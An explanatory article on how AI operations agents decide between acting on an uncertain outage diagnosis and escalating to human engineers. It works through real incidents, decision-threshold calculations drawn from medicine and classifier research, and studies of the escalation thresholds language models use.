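# When an AI operations agent should act on an uncertain diagnosis or escalate to humans

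## How outages are handled and what an operations agent must decide

An AI operations agent is a language model with tools to read a running computer service's data and, where its owners permit, change the service. Companies use these agents during incidents, when a live service fails or degrades and someone must respond. The agent tries to work out why the service is failing and how to restore it, using incomplete data while customers wait. It must eventually either act on its best diagnosis, which is often uncertain, or escalate, which means handing the decision and the evidence so far to a human. Engineers faced the same decision long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

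### One outage, from alert to recovery

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, changed the permissions on one of its databases. Every five minutes, a query on that database generated a file that Cloudflare's software used to tell human visitors from bots. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and that software began to fail (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

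Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, engineers started investigating a minute later, and by 11:35 they had opened an incident call. The most obvious symptom was trouble in Workers KV, a storage service on which other Cloudflare products depend, so the engineers spent the next hour and a half trying to relieve it by shifting traffic and limiting accounts. Some of them also suspected an attack, because the errors kept stopping and starting, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run of the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's own network, went down at the same time by coincidence, which made it look as if someone was attacking both.

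At 13:05 the engineers routed Workers KV and a login product around the failing software, and errors fell. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing and distributing new bot files and tested an old one. At 14:30 they sent the old file to the whole network, and most traffic recovered. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of an hour, and the last services came back at 17:06.

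*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. People under pressure tend to go through the stages out of order. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, tried several remedies before they had a diagnosis. The learning stage is usually a written review. Google starts its review as soon as the incident is over, and the review covers how detection and communication went as well as what broke.

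### What the responder can see

An alert goes to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to answer alerts, including at night and on weekends. The engineer has three main sources of evidence. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as failed requests per second or memory in use. Logs are records that programs write about individual events. A trace follows one request, such as a customer's attempt to pay, through all the services that handle it and shows how long it spent in each.

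Metrics, logs and traces all have gaps. Metrics take few resources to collect and are easy to graph, but Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of operations agents, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, that very different failures can produce the same curve. Logs hold more detail, but their formats vary from one component to the next. Traces come closest to showing what led to what, but most systems record only a sample of requests, and a trace can break off where one service calls another.

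A second difficulty is that failures spread from one component to another. A slow component makes its callers retry, the retries add load elsewhere, and the component with the worst-looking graph may not be the cause. According to Eshun and colleagues, the root cause is usually several steps away from the symptom. Sometimes the measurement that would settle the diagnosis doesn't exist because nobody set up the system to record it. Better analysis of the existing data won't help then, so the agent has to take another measurement or report that it cannot tell its remaining explanations apart. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this a requirement for any operations agent in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*.

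### Restoring service and removing the cause

The root cause is the fault that started the failure. A mitigation is an action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a new version of a payment service that never frees its memory. As memory fills, the program stalls, payments slow down, the checkout retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alert fires. Restarting the program empties the memory and helps for a while. Rollback, returning the software to its earlier version, removes the fault. Even then, the incident is over only when response times and the queues behind the service return to acceptable levels.

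Cloudflare's outage shows the same split. The bypass at 13:05 reduced the damage without touching the bot file. Engineers restored traffic at 14:30 with the old file. They had stopped the bad file from spreading but still had to repair the query that produced it. Neither step required a complete explanation of the failure. This matters for an agent with an uncertain diagnosis because some mitigations work for a whole family of causes. According to O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, nobody needs to page an expert at 2 a.m. if the mitigation will hold until morning.

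### From reading to writing

Unlike older monitoring software, an operations agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found. It may notice a delay, pull the traces for that period, see that one service is slow and then look up what changed there. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu describes an agent used by the Amazon team that runs the Kiro coding assistant. An alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling midway. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds later, the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket, along with the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next action. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity shortage, and the on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

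That agent completes about 250 investigations in a typical month, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. If it reads the wrong log, it wastes a little time. An agent that can write to production, the live system that customers use, may restart programs, move traffic or replace software. If it acts on a mistaken diagnosis, it changes the service and also alters the evidence. For example, a restart may clear the memory that an engineer would have wanted to inspect.

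Google runs both a read-only agent and one that can make changes, as *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes. The read-only agent, AI Alert, has about two minutes to gather relevant facts before an alert reaches a human. The other, AI Operator, carries out fixes by itself in minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. These rules are part of a wider scheme of autonomy levels.

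Most systems in published research cannot change the service they monitor. Zhu and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could change the service, both within a restricted set of actions. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison in production showing that it improved recovery. Commercial use is ahead of this evidence. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's agent Devin Oncall, launched in October 2026, often repairs medium-severity problems at one customer before it pages an engineer. The agent also found and fixed all 17 faults in a benchmark called SREGym-Lite.

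The same developers say that agents in large, old production systems still stop at the first plausible cause, and they run a second agent to challenge the first one's reasoning. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, writing that the models are superb at reading logs and traces but still mistake correlation for causation. An agent with permission to act can therefore act quickly on a wrong diagnosis even when it is well informed.

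### Four choices at any moment

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent's next step as a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. During an outage, it helps to group queries and tests together as ways to gather evidence, and to separate actions meant to fix the failure from those that only keep it from getting worse. The agent can then apply a fix, gather more evidence, put the system in a holding state, or escalate.

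Fixes include rollbacks, restarts and drains (moving traffic away from a machine, cluster or region). A fix also tests the diagnosis. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, says a hypothesis can be tested either by comparing it with what the system is already doing or by making a controlled change to the system. AI Operator waits for a set period after a fix, and if the alert has not cleared, it begins a new investigation with the failed attempt as evidence.

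More evidence is worth gathering when it can distinguish between the remaining explanations. Suppose an application cannot reach its database, and the cause is either the network or the database refusing connections. Logging in to the database with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal, while checking the error graph again would not help tell the two causes apart. Tests can also have side effects. Google warns that turning on detailed logging can make a slow service slower, which makes it hard to tell whether the original fault or the logging is to blame.

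A holding state is a limited operating mode that stops harm from growing while the cause is unknown. Google advises that if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system may be better than letting it keep running. Freezing stops the damage from spreading, but customers lose the service for a time.

Escalation brings in someone who may know things that aren't in the logs, such as a migration that another team started that morning. But that person needs time to wake up, read and decide, and may know no more than the agent. Good notes shorten the delay. For example, when AI Operator cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it posts its whole investigation history for the engineer who takes over.

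An agent can combine these choices, for example by paging the engineer on call and starting a rollback in the same minute, so that a human is already awake if the rollback fails. Cloudflare's engineers also combined steps when they stopped distributing new files while testing an old one. But two responders changing the same system can undo each other's work or misread each other's results, so Google's control software checks for other actions under way before allowing an agent's change. Saving the logs before a restart is another easy precaution.

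### The cost of a wrong action and the cost of waiting

A wrong action can leave the fault in place and add a new one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that an agent's mistake can spread further and faster than a human operator's. They also note that an action's risk can depend on when it is taken. Draining a cluster, for example, is low risk on a quiet day but high risk when the rest of the region is at peak load. Rollbacks can also do hidden harm, because when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, returning to an old version may remove security patches and fixes that came with the newer ones.

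Waiting costs money for as long as the service is down, and sometimes afterwards, as Cloudflare's login backlog showed. The amount is hard to establish, partly because many published figures come from companies that sell monitoring software. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) comes from the independent research unit of Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. In the institute's 2025 survey, 57% of operators put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000, and 20% above $1 million. Only 94 operators answered that question, and they gave estimates. Their totals cover the period from the start of the outage to full recovery and include lost opportunities and damage to reputation, so they indicate the scale of the loss but not a rate per minute.

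Responders can see lost sales on a graph during an outage, but they can only guess how much harm a mistaken fix would do until someone tries it. This can make acting seem less risky than it is.

### A checkout that fails after a release

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its software. Ten minutes later its checkout stops working, and the shop begins to lose $1,000 a minute. An operations agent reads the metrics, the logs and the record of recent changes. It estimates a 70% probability that the release caused the failure and a 30% probability that something else did, such as a failure at the payment company, an expired security certificate or an overloaded database.

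The timing justifies much of that 70%. Google's handbook notes that a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, and recommends starting with recent changes. Rachleff and colleagues are stricter, and call a recent deployment "a lead to investigate, not a causal explanation". Cloudflare's outage supports their caution. On the day of the failure, the company was moving customers to a new version of the traffic software that was failing. An agent that looked for the latest change would have found this migration and had a convincing explanation, but the migration was unrelated to the fault, which came from a permission change in a database.

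The shop's agent has all four choices. It can roll back the release. It can spend a few minutes checking whether the failures come only from servers running the new version. It can switch off payment but let customers keep their baskets, which saves some of the orders and postpones finding the cause. Or it can page the on-call engineer, with or without starting the rollback first.

Whether 70% is enough to act on depends on the action threshold, the probability of being right above which acting is better than escalating. That threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do to this particular shop. A shop that can reverse a mistaken rollback in two minutes has reason to try one on fairly weak evidence. But if the old version cannot read the orders that customers placed through the new one, the same rollback could lose those orders, and the agent should be much surer before it acts.

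## A probability threshold for acting, taken from medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for this decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor estimates the probability that the patient has the disease and gives the treatment if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold is lower the more the treatment helps people who have the disease and the less it harms those who don't.

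Doctors roughly follow such thresholds without calculating them. Malaria can kill quickly, so they may treat it even when it isn't very likely, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these two examples to show how much thresholds can differ. Thresholds can also apply to referrals. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of care in rural Burkina Faso, includes the decision to refer a patient to a higher level of care. An operations agent makes a similar choice when it leaves an outage to an engineer.

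### Deriving the threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, lay out the original model as four outcomes, each with a value. U₁ is the value of treating a patient who has the disease, and U₂ of treating one who doesn't. U₃ is the value of leaving a sick patient untreated, and U₄ of leaving a healthy one alone. If p is the probability of disease, the average values of the two choices are:

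- treat: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂
- don't treat: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

The benefit of a right treatment, B, is U₁ − U₃, which is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. The harm of a wrong treatment, H, is U₄ − U₂, which is how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had it. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. At the threshold, p*, the two sides are equal:

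- p* × B = (1 − p*) × H
- p* × B + p* × H = H
- p* = H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. It is 50% when the two are equal and 75% when the harm is three times the benefit. The formula assumes that the doctor must decide without further tests.

### The threshold for rolling back the checkout

The online shop with the failing checkout is losing $1,000 a minute, and its agent is 70% sure that the new release caused the failure. In this example, a rollback would end the outage in 5 minutes if the agent is right, while an engineer would take 25. The agent pages the engineer immediately, whether or not it rolls back, so a wrong rollback doesn't delay the engineer's work. "Escalating" here means leaving the fix to the engineer.

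A correct rollback costs the shop $5,000 in lost sales and escalating costs $25,000, so the benefit of a correct rollback is B = $20,000. After a wrong rollback, the engineer still has to end the outage, so the shop loses the same $25,000 plus the cost of any harm the rollback itself does.

If the agent can reverse a mistaken rollback in a couple of minutes, H might be $2,000. The threshold is then 2,000 / 22,000, or 9%, and the agent should roll back because it puts the probability of its diagnosis at 70%. If the rollback would destroy customers' orders, H might be $500,000. The threshold is then 500,000 / 520,000, or 96%, and the agent should leave the decision to the engineer, even though its evidence and the 70% probability are the same.

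Paging an engineer at once also lowers the threshold. If the agent waited to see whether its rollback worked before paging, a wrong rollback would delay the engineer by 5 minutes and cost another $5,000. For the easily reversed rollback, this would raise the threshold from 9% to 26%. The calculation leaves out the cost of waking an engineer unnecessarily, which a team with frequent alerts would have to include.

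Now take a case in between, where a wrong rollback would lose some orders that staff could restore by hand, at a cost of $60,000. The threshold is 60,000 / 80,000, or 75%, so a 70% diagnosis falls just short. The average costs agree:

- roll back now: 0.7 × $5,000 + 0.3 × $85,000 = $3,500 + $25,500 = $29,000
- escalate: $25,000

Escalating is $4,000 cheaper on average, although the agent's diagnosis is probably right.

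### What a check is worth

Before choosing between these two options, the agent could spend two minutes checking whether the failures come only from servers running the new version. Suppose first that this check is always right. In the 70% of cases where the release is to blame, the agent rolls back after two minutes and the outage ends after seven, costing $7,000. In the other 30%, the agent leaves the release alone and the engineer ends the outage after 25 minutes.

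- perfect check, then the right choice: 0.7 × $7,000 + 0.3 × $25,000 = $4,900 + $7,500 = $12,400

Without the check, the agent's best option costs $25,000. The check therefore saves $12,600 on average, and this saving is its value of information. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the idea in 1966. He asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its competitors' lowest bid in advance. The answer depends on how much better the company could bid if it knew.

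An instant check would be worth $14,000, so the two-minute delay costs $1,400. That is less than two full minutes of lost sales because the engineer is already at work, so the delay matters only in the 70% of cases where the agent's rollback would have ended the outage.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose this one correctly blames the release in 90% of the cases where the release is at fault (its sensitivity), and correctly clears it in 90% of the cases where it is not (its specificity). If the agent does what the check indicates, there are four possible outcomes:

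| Release at fault? | Result of the check | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blames the release | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | $7,000 | $4,410 |
| Yes | Clears the release | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | $25,000 | $1,750 |
| No | Clears the release | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | $25,000 | $6,750 |
| No | Blames the release | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | $85,000 | $2,550 |

The total is $15,460, so this check is still worth $9,540. If the result points to the release, the agent's probability that the release caused the outage rises from 70% to 0.63 / 0.66, or 95%. If the result points away from the release, that probability falls to 0.07 / 0.34, or 21%. The check is valuable because these two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If both results led to the same decision, the check would save nothing, even if it improved the agent's understanding of the outage.

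The same check can therefore be valuable for one rollback and useless for another. At a 70% probability, the average costs are:

| Harm of a wrong rollback | Roll back now | Escalate | Perfect check first | 90% check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $11,600 | $25,000 | $12,400 | $13,720 |
| $60,000 | $29,000 | $25,000 | $12,400 | $15,460 |
| $500,000 | $161,000 | $25,000 | $12,400 | $28,660 |

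Even a perfect check isn't worth a two-minute wait before the easily reversed rollback. The agent should escalate the $500,000 rollback whatever the result of the 90% check, because a result that points to the release raises the probability that the release is the cause to only 95%, which is below the threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer added tests to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The expanded model has two probability thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should run the test and act on the result.

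The two thresholds for the $60,000 rollback come from comparing the average cost of each option as p changes. Escalating always costs $25,000, rolling back at once costs $85,000 − $80,000p, and using the 90% check costs $31,000 − $22,200p. Checking becomes cheaper than escalating when p passes 6,000 / 22,200, or 27%. Rolling back at once becomes cheaper than checking when p passes 54,000 / 57,800, or 93%. The agent should therefore run the check when p is between 27% and 93%.

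Even that range may be too narrow. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the model assumes every test gives a yes or a no, but many tests give a number. The person using the test can choose how extreme that number must be to count as a yes, and the best cut-off depends on the probability of disease before the test. Because the model ignores this, it recommends too little testing.

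The agent's check also gives a number, since it compares the error rate on new servers with the rate on old ones. If the agent treats only a very large difference as evidence against the release, the check might catch 60% of bad releases instead of 90%, but wrongly flag only 1 in 200 good ones. For the $500,000 rollback, acting on the check with this stricter cutoff would cost $18,190 on average, compared with $25,000 for escalating, so a check that had looked useless would save almost $7,000.

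### The same rule in classifiers and software assistants

Engineers had worked out an equivalent rule for machines before Pauker and Kassirer published theirs. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. Researchers now call this the reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues explain that the system can pass rejected cases to a human expert.

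Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and c to a rejection, in which the system declines to answer. An answer that is right with probability p has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when 1 − p is less than c, or when p is greater than 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that allows c to vary from case to case, as it would for an agent if paging someone at 3 a.m. carries a higher penalty than paging them at noon.

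This rule applies to the checkout if costs are measured relative to a correct rollback. Escalating then costs $20,000 and a wrong rollback costs $80,000. A rejection (escalating) therefore costs a quarter as much as an error (a wrong rollback), so c is 0.25 and the threshold is again 75%.

Chow's rule deals with cases where the evidence supports more than one conclusion. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these from cases unlike anything in the system's training data. A system may calculate a high probability for an unfamiliar case, but there is little reason to trust it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before the system makes a prediction. An operations agent could use a similar filter to escalate any outage that looks unlike earlier ones, even if the agent's diagnosis has a high probability.

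*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to software assistants. LookOut, a Microsoft program, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned each choice two values, one for when the user wanted the help and one for when the user didn't.

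Asking usually annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted appointment does, but takes longer than simply creating an appointment the user wanted. This gives two probability thresholds. LookOut should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the higher one. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

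LookOut's uncertainty was about what the user wanted, so it could ask the one person who knew. But an engineer may have no more information about an outage than the agent has. Another of Horvitz's principles, that an uncertain system should do less but do it correctly, applies more directly to outages. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the right week and left the user to choose. Switching off only the shop's payments would follow the same principle.

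### When the costs are guesses

Doctors rarely use the treatment threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that the thresholds it produces have seemed implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. They suggest that people may not make decisions by averaging harms and benefits, or that researchers may have applied the model to problems it doesn't fit. The formula may also leave out things that doctors and patients care about, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the disease. If the shop's owner minds losing a customer's order twice as much as its cash value suggests, H rises from $60,000 to $120,000, and the threshold rises from 75% to 86%.

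An agent will seldom know H this precisely, but it may not need to. If a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right and the benefit is $20,000, rolling back and escalating cost the same when H is about $47,000, so the agent only has to judge whether a wrong rollback would cost more or less than that. If it can't tell, a check is usually safer. At 70%, the two-minute check with 90% accuracy is the cheapest option for any H between about $10,000 and $378,000. For the $60,000 rollback, the agent would still be right to run the check even if its estimate of H were off by a factor of five in either direction.

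Rare disasters are harder to allow for. Suppose a wrong rollback costs $2,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case it corrupts the order database and costs $5.8 million. The average harm is then about $60,000, and the correct threshold is 75%. An agent that learned from experience would probably set it much lower, because even after 50 wrong rollbacks there is a 60% chance that none of them has corrupted the database. If the agent had seen only the $2,000 cases, it would set the threshold at 9%.

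More records of ordinary rollbacks won't solve this quickly. Someone has to work out the worst possible outcome, for example by checking whether the old version can write to the order database at all. Using the average also assumes that the shop can afford an occasional loss of $5.8 million. If such a loss would bankrupt it, the owner has good reason to require more than 75%, or to forbid the agent from making that kind of rollback.

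### When the human or the fix can fail

The calculation so far assumes that the engineer always finds the right fix. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one. The small model is right with probability p and the larger one with probability q. A wrong answer carries a penalty L, and handing over carries a penalty γ. The average penalty is therefore γ + (1 − q) × L for handing over and (1 − p) × L for answering, so the small model should hand over when p is below q − γ/L. In Shaikh's simulation, the larger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for handing over is 0.15 times the penalty for a wrong answer, which gives a threshold of 75%. If the larger model were always right, the threshold would be 85%.

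The same thing happens at the shop if the engineer has a 10% chance of making a mistake that also costs $60,000. This adds $6,000 to the average cost of leaving the outage to the engineer. A correct rollback avoids that risk, so its benefit rises to $26,000, and the threshold falls from 75% to 60,000 / 86,000, or just under 70%. The agent should now roll back, but its confidence is only barely above the threshold.

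This result depends on which cases the engineer gets wrong. After a wrong rollback, the engineer still has to end the outage and faces the same risk of making a mistake, so the engineer's mistakes strengthen the case for acting only in cases where the agent would have been right. If the engineer goes wrong only in the obscure cases that also mislead the agent, the threshold stays at 75%. Shaikh's simulation assumes that the larger model is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, and Shaikh warns that this makes the results look better than they should.

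*Threshold analysis* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that sometimes fail even when the diagnosis is right. If rolling back a faulty release restores the checkout only 80% of the time, and does no harm when it fails, its average benefit drops from $20,000 to $16,000. The threshold for the $60,000 rollback then rises to 79%. So even an agent that is certain of the cause needs to consider whether its remedy will work.

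### When the outage changes while the agent waits

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, and that a doctor's threshold for treating changes as the patient gets better or worse.

Suppose the shop's losses double to $2,000 a minute after the first five minutes, perhaps because failed payments are clogging its other services. Waiting 25 minutes for the engineer now costs $45,000, so a correct rollback saves $40,000. With H still at $60,000, the threshold falls to 60%, and the agent should act on its 70% diagnosis. Suppose instead that losses stay at $1,000 a minute, but the new version may only be slow while it loads its data, and has an even chance of recovering by itself after ten minutes. The average benefit of rolling back a faulty release falls to $12,500, and the threshold rises to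 83%.

The threshold also depends on how close the engineer is to a fix. If 15 minutes have passed and the engineer is still on course to finish at the 25-minute mark, a rollback can save at most five minutes of sales, so the threshold for the $60,000 rollback is 92%. An agent that sets its threshold at the start of an outage and never updates it will be too ready to intervene when the engineer is nearly done.

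Waiting can also bring evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that ignored future evidence handed over 68% of tasks, mostly at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. A rule that considered what later steps might reveal handed over 40%, raised the share of correct final answers to 96% and used less computing. Shaikh generated the evidence artificially, so these figures don't show how much a real model would gain. Shaikh's test on real coding models used a fixed threshold, not the rule that looks ahead.

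An agent sometimes acts before anything has failed, for example when a disk is filling up. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the original formula can then count the same risk twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. They instead treat the condition as certain and consider treatment worthwhile when the risk of the bad outcome is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. If clearing the disk prevents 80% of failures from a full disk but causes an equally bad failure 2% of the time, the agent should clear it when the risk of failure is above 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%.

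### Applying the rule to language models

Researchers have begun to build rules like these into language models. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action with an uncertainty score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system passes the decision to a larger model and accepts whatever action that model proposes. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a broader move from agents that simply decline when unsure to agents that look for the source of their uncertainty or ask a question to reduce it.

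A simpler method is to tell a model the penalty for mistakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer to a factual question scored 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also asked for a confidence score and gave the models some principles about honesty. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, so the model should answer when p is above 70%.

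Before the new instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the instructions, it answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. The researchers then made it guess at the questions it had declined, which showed that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers while still giving 81% of its right ones. This is a real improvement, but a model that followed the payoffs with accurate probabilities would have got less than 30% of its answers wrong.

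In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the threshold each model uses when nobody gives it one. They asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They also told each model how accurate a simple prediction would be, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a high credit score. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. They defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

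The thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%, which means that some models would usually escalate even with a 100% chance of being right. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5 mini had a threshold of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5 nano had one of 91%. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so the figures are out of date, but a company can use the same method to test any model before letting it act.

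The researchers also tried to change the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, the same ratio as for the $60,000 rollback, and scored them against the correct threshold of 75%. GPT-5 mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer before choosing. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, stating the cost alone made almost no difference, but combining it with longer reasoning raised the share from 62% to 79%.

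DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better results still by training the Qwen model to read the accuracy from the prompt, work out the average cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. Without the accuracy figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the same arithmetic. At the four-to-one cost ratio, its share of correct choices then fell to between 48% and 68%. An operations agent has to estimate its own accuracy during an outage, and a miscalibrated estimate can lead to the wrong choice even if the agent does the arithmetic correctly.

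## Google's rule of restoring service before finding the cause

Engineers can often restore a service without knowing why it failed, and Google tells its engineers to try this first. In the troubleshooting chapter of its handbook, Google warns that their first response to a major outage may be to look for the root cause, and adds, "Ignore that instinct!" They should instead get the system working as well as it can, for example by diverting traffic from a broken cluster or turning off parts of the system to reduce the load. Finding the cause doesn't help customers if the whole service collapses in the meantime. Flying instructors similarly teach new pilots to fly the aircraft first, then work out what is wrong with it.

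Google admits that new reliability engineers find this rule unsettling, especially if they used to develop products. A completely rewritten edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* has since come out, but the book's web page still links to the original chapter.

Jennifer Mace writes in an essay for O'Reilly that engineers need generic mitigations to follow this rule. These are actions that help in many kinds of outage and that responders can use without fully understanding the outage. Mace argues that making diagnosis faster is very hard, because if engineers could easily find faults, they mostly wouldn't have caused them. Building a few widely useful mitigations in advance is easier. Teams should therefore try to restore service to customers sooner, even if the final fix comes much later.

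Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, extend the rule to automation. In March 2023, several of Google's network devices failed at almost the same time, causing a six-day outage that affected an estimated 70% of services to some degree. They conclude that when a signal clearly identifies a failure, software should sometimes apply the mitigation at once and leave finding the root cause for later.

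### Six standard mitigations

Each mitigation works only under certain conditions. Most of the conditions below come from Mace's essay or Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on overloads that spread from server to server.

| Mitigation | What the responder does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns software, configuration or data to an earlier version | A recent change caused the failure, and the earlier version still works with current data |
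| Drain | Moves traffic to another machine, cluster or region | The fault stays behind, the destination has room, and customers aren't tied to one location |
| Adding capacity | Starts more copies of a program | Spare machines exist, and the databases behind the program can take the extra load |
| Degrading | Turns off optional features or returns simpler results | Engineers built the reduced mode in advance, and the service can tell essential work from the rest |
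| Blocking | Rejects certain requests | The harmful requests have something in common, such as a sender, that harmless ones lack |
| Quarantine | Isolates one part of the service, such as an overused database row | The rest of the service can run without that part |

Responders can combine mitigations. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that every Gemini model depends on. Engineers rolled back the change and added capacity to the filter, and service returned an hour and 41 minutes after the first alert, according to Google Cloud (2026).

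Mace warns that many teams believe they have a safe rollback and discover during an outage that they don't. Teams should use their mitigations regularly, both for practice and because nobody can predict all the side effects in a complex system.

### One action for several causes

Suppose one region of a service is failing. An agent puts the probability of a faulty release in that region at 50%, overload at 20%, failing hardware at 20% and corrupted data at 10%. Draining the region, which means sending its traffic to other regions, would help with any of the first three causes, so it has a 90% chance of helping even though no single cause is above 50%. It would not help with corrupted data, because the other regions hold copies of the same data. Rolling back the release has only a 50% chance of helping.

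The agent should therefore compare the action threshold with the probability that the action will work. With a threshold of 75%, the agent would escalate if it looked only at its leading diagnosis, but would drain the region if it added up the probabilities of all the causes that draining would fix. It doesn't yet need to find out which of the three more likely causes is right, since it would drain the region in all three cases.

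Checking whether the other regions have room is more useful. If there is a 20% chance that they don't, whatever the cause, the drain's chance of helping falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which is just below the threshold. The agent can usually check this on a graph of spare capacity.

The agent also has to stop the release from reaching the other regions. Mace describes a responder who drains one copy of a service because of a bad release and sees the same errors half an hour later when the next copy upgrades. Mace concedes that a responder must diagnose a failure far enough to know what kind it is. In this example, that means knowing that the fault is confined to one region and will stay there.

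### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, failed in all its regions at once on 12 June 2025. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

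On 29 May Google had begun releasing a new quota check, one region at a time. The new code had a bug but ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so every region looked healthy after the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing, restarting and crashing again in every region.

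Engineers began investigating within two minutes and identified the root cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a red button. The engineers had it ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying it everywhere within 40. Although the switch already existed, preparing and applying it took about three times as long as the diagnosis.

Several standard mitigations would have failed. Draining traffic to another region wouldn't have helped, because every region had the bad policy, and extra copies of Service Control would have crashed like the others. The engineers had to know which code was crashing before they could turn it off, but they could wait until service returned to find out why the policy had blank fields.

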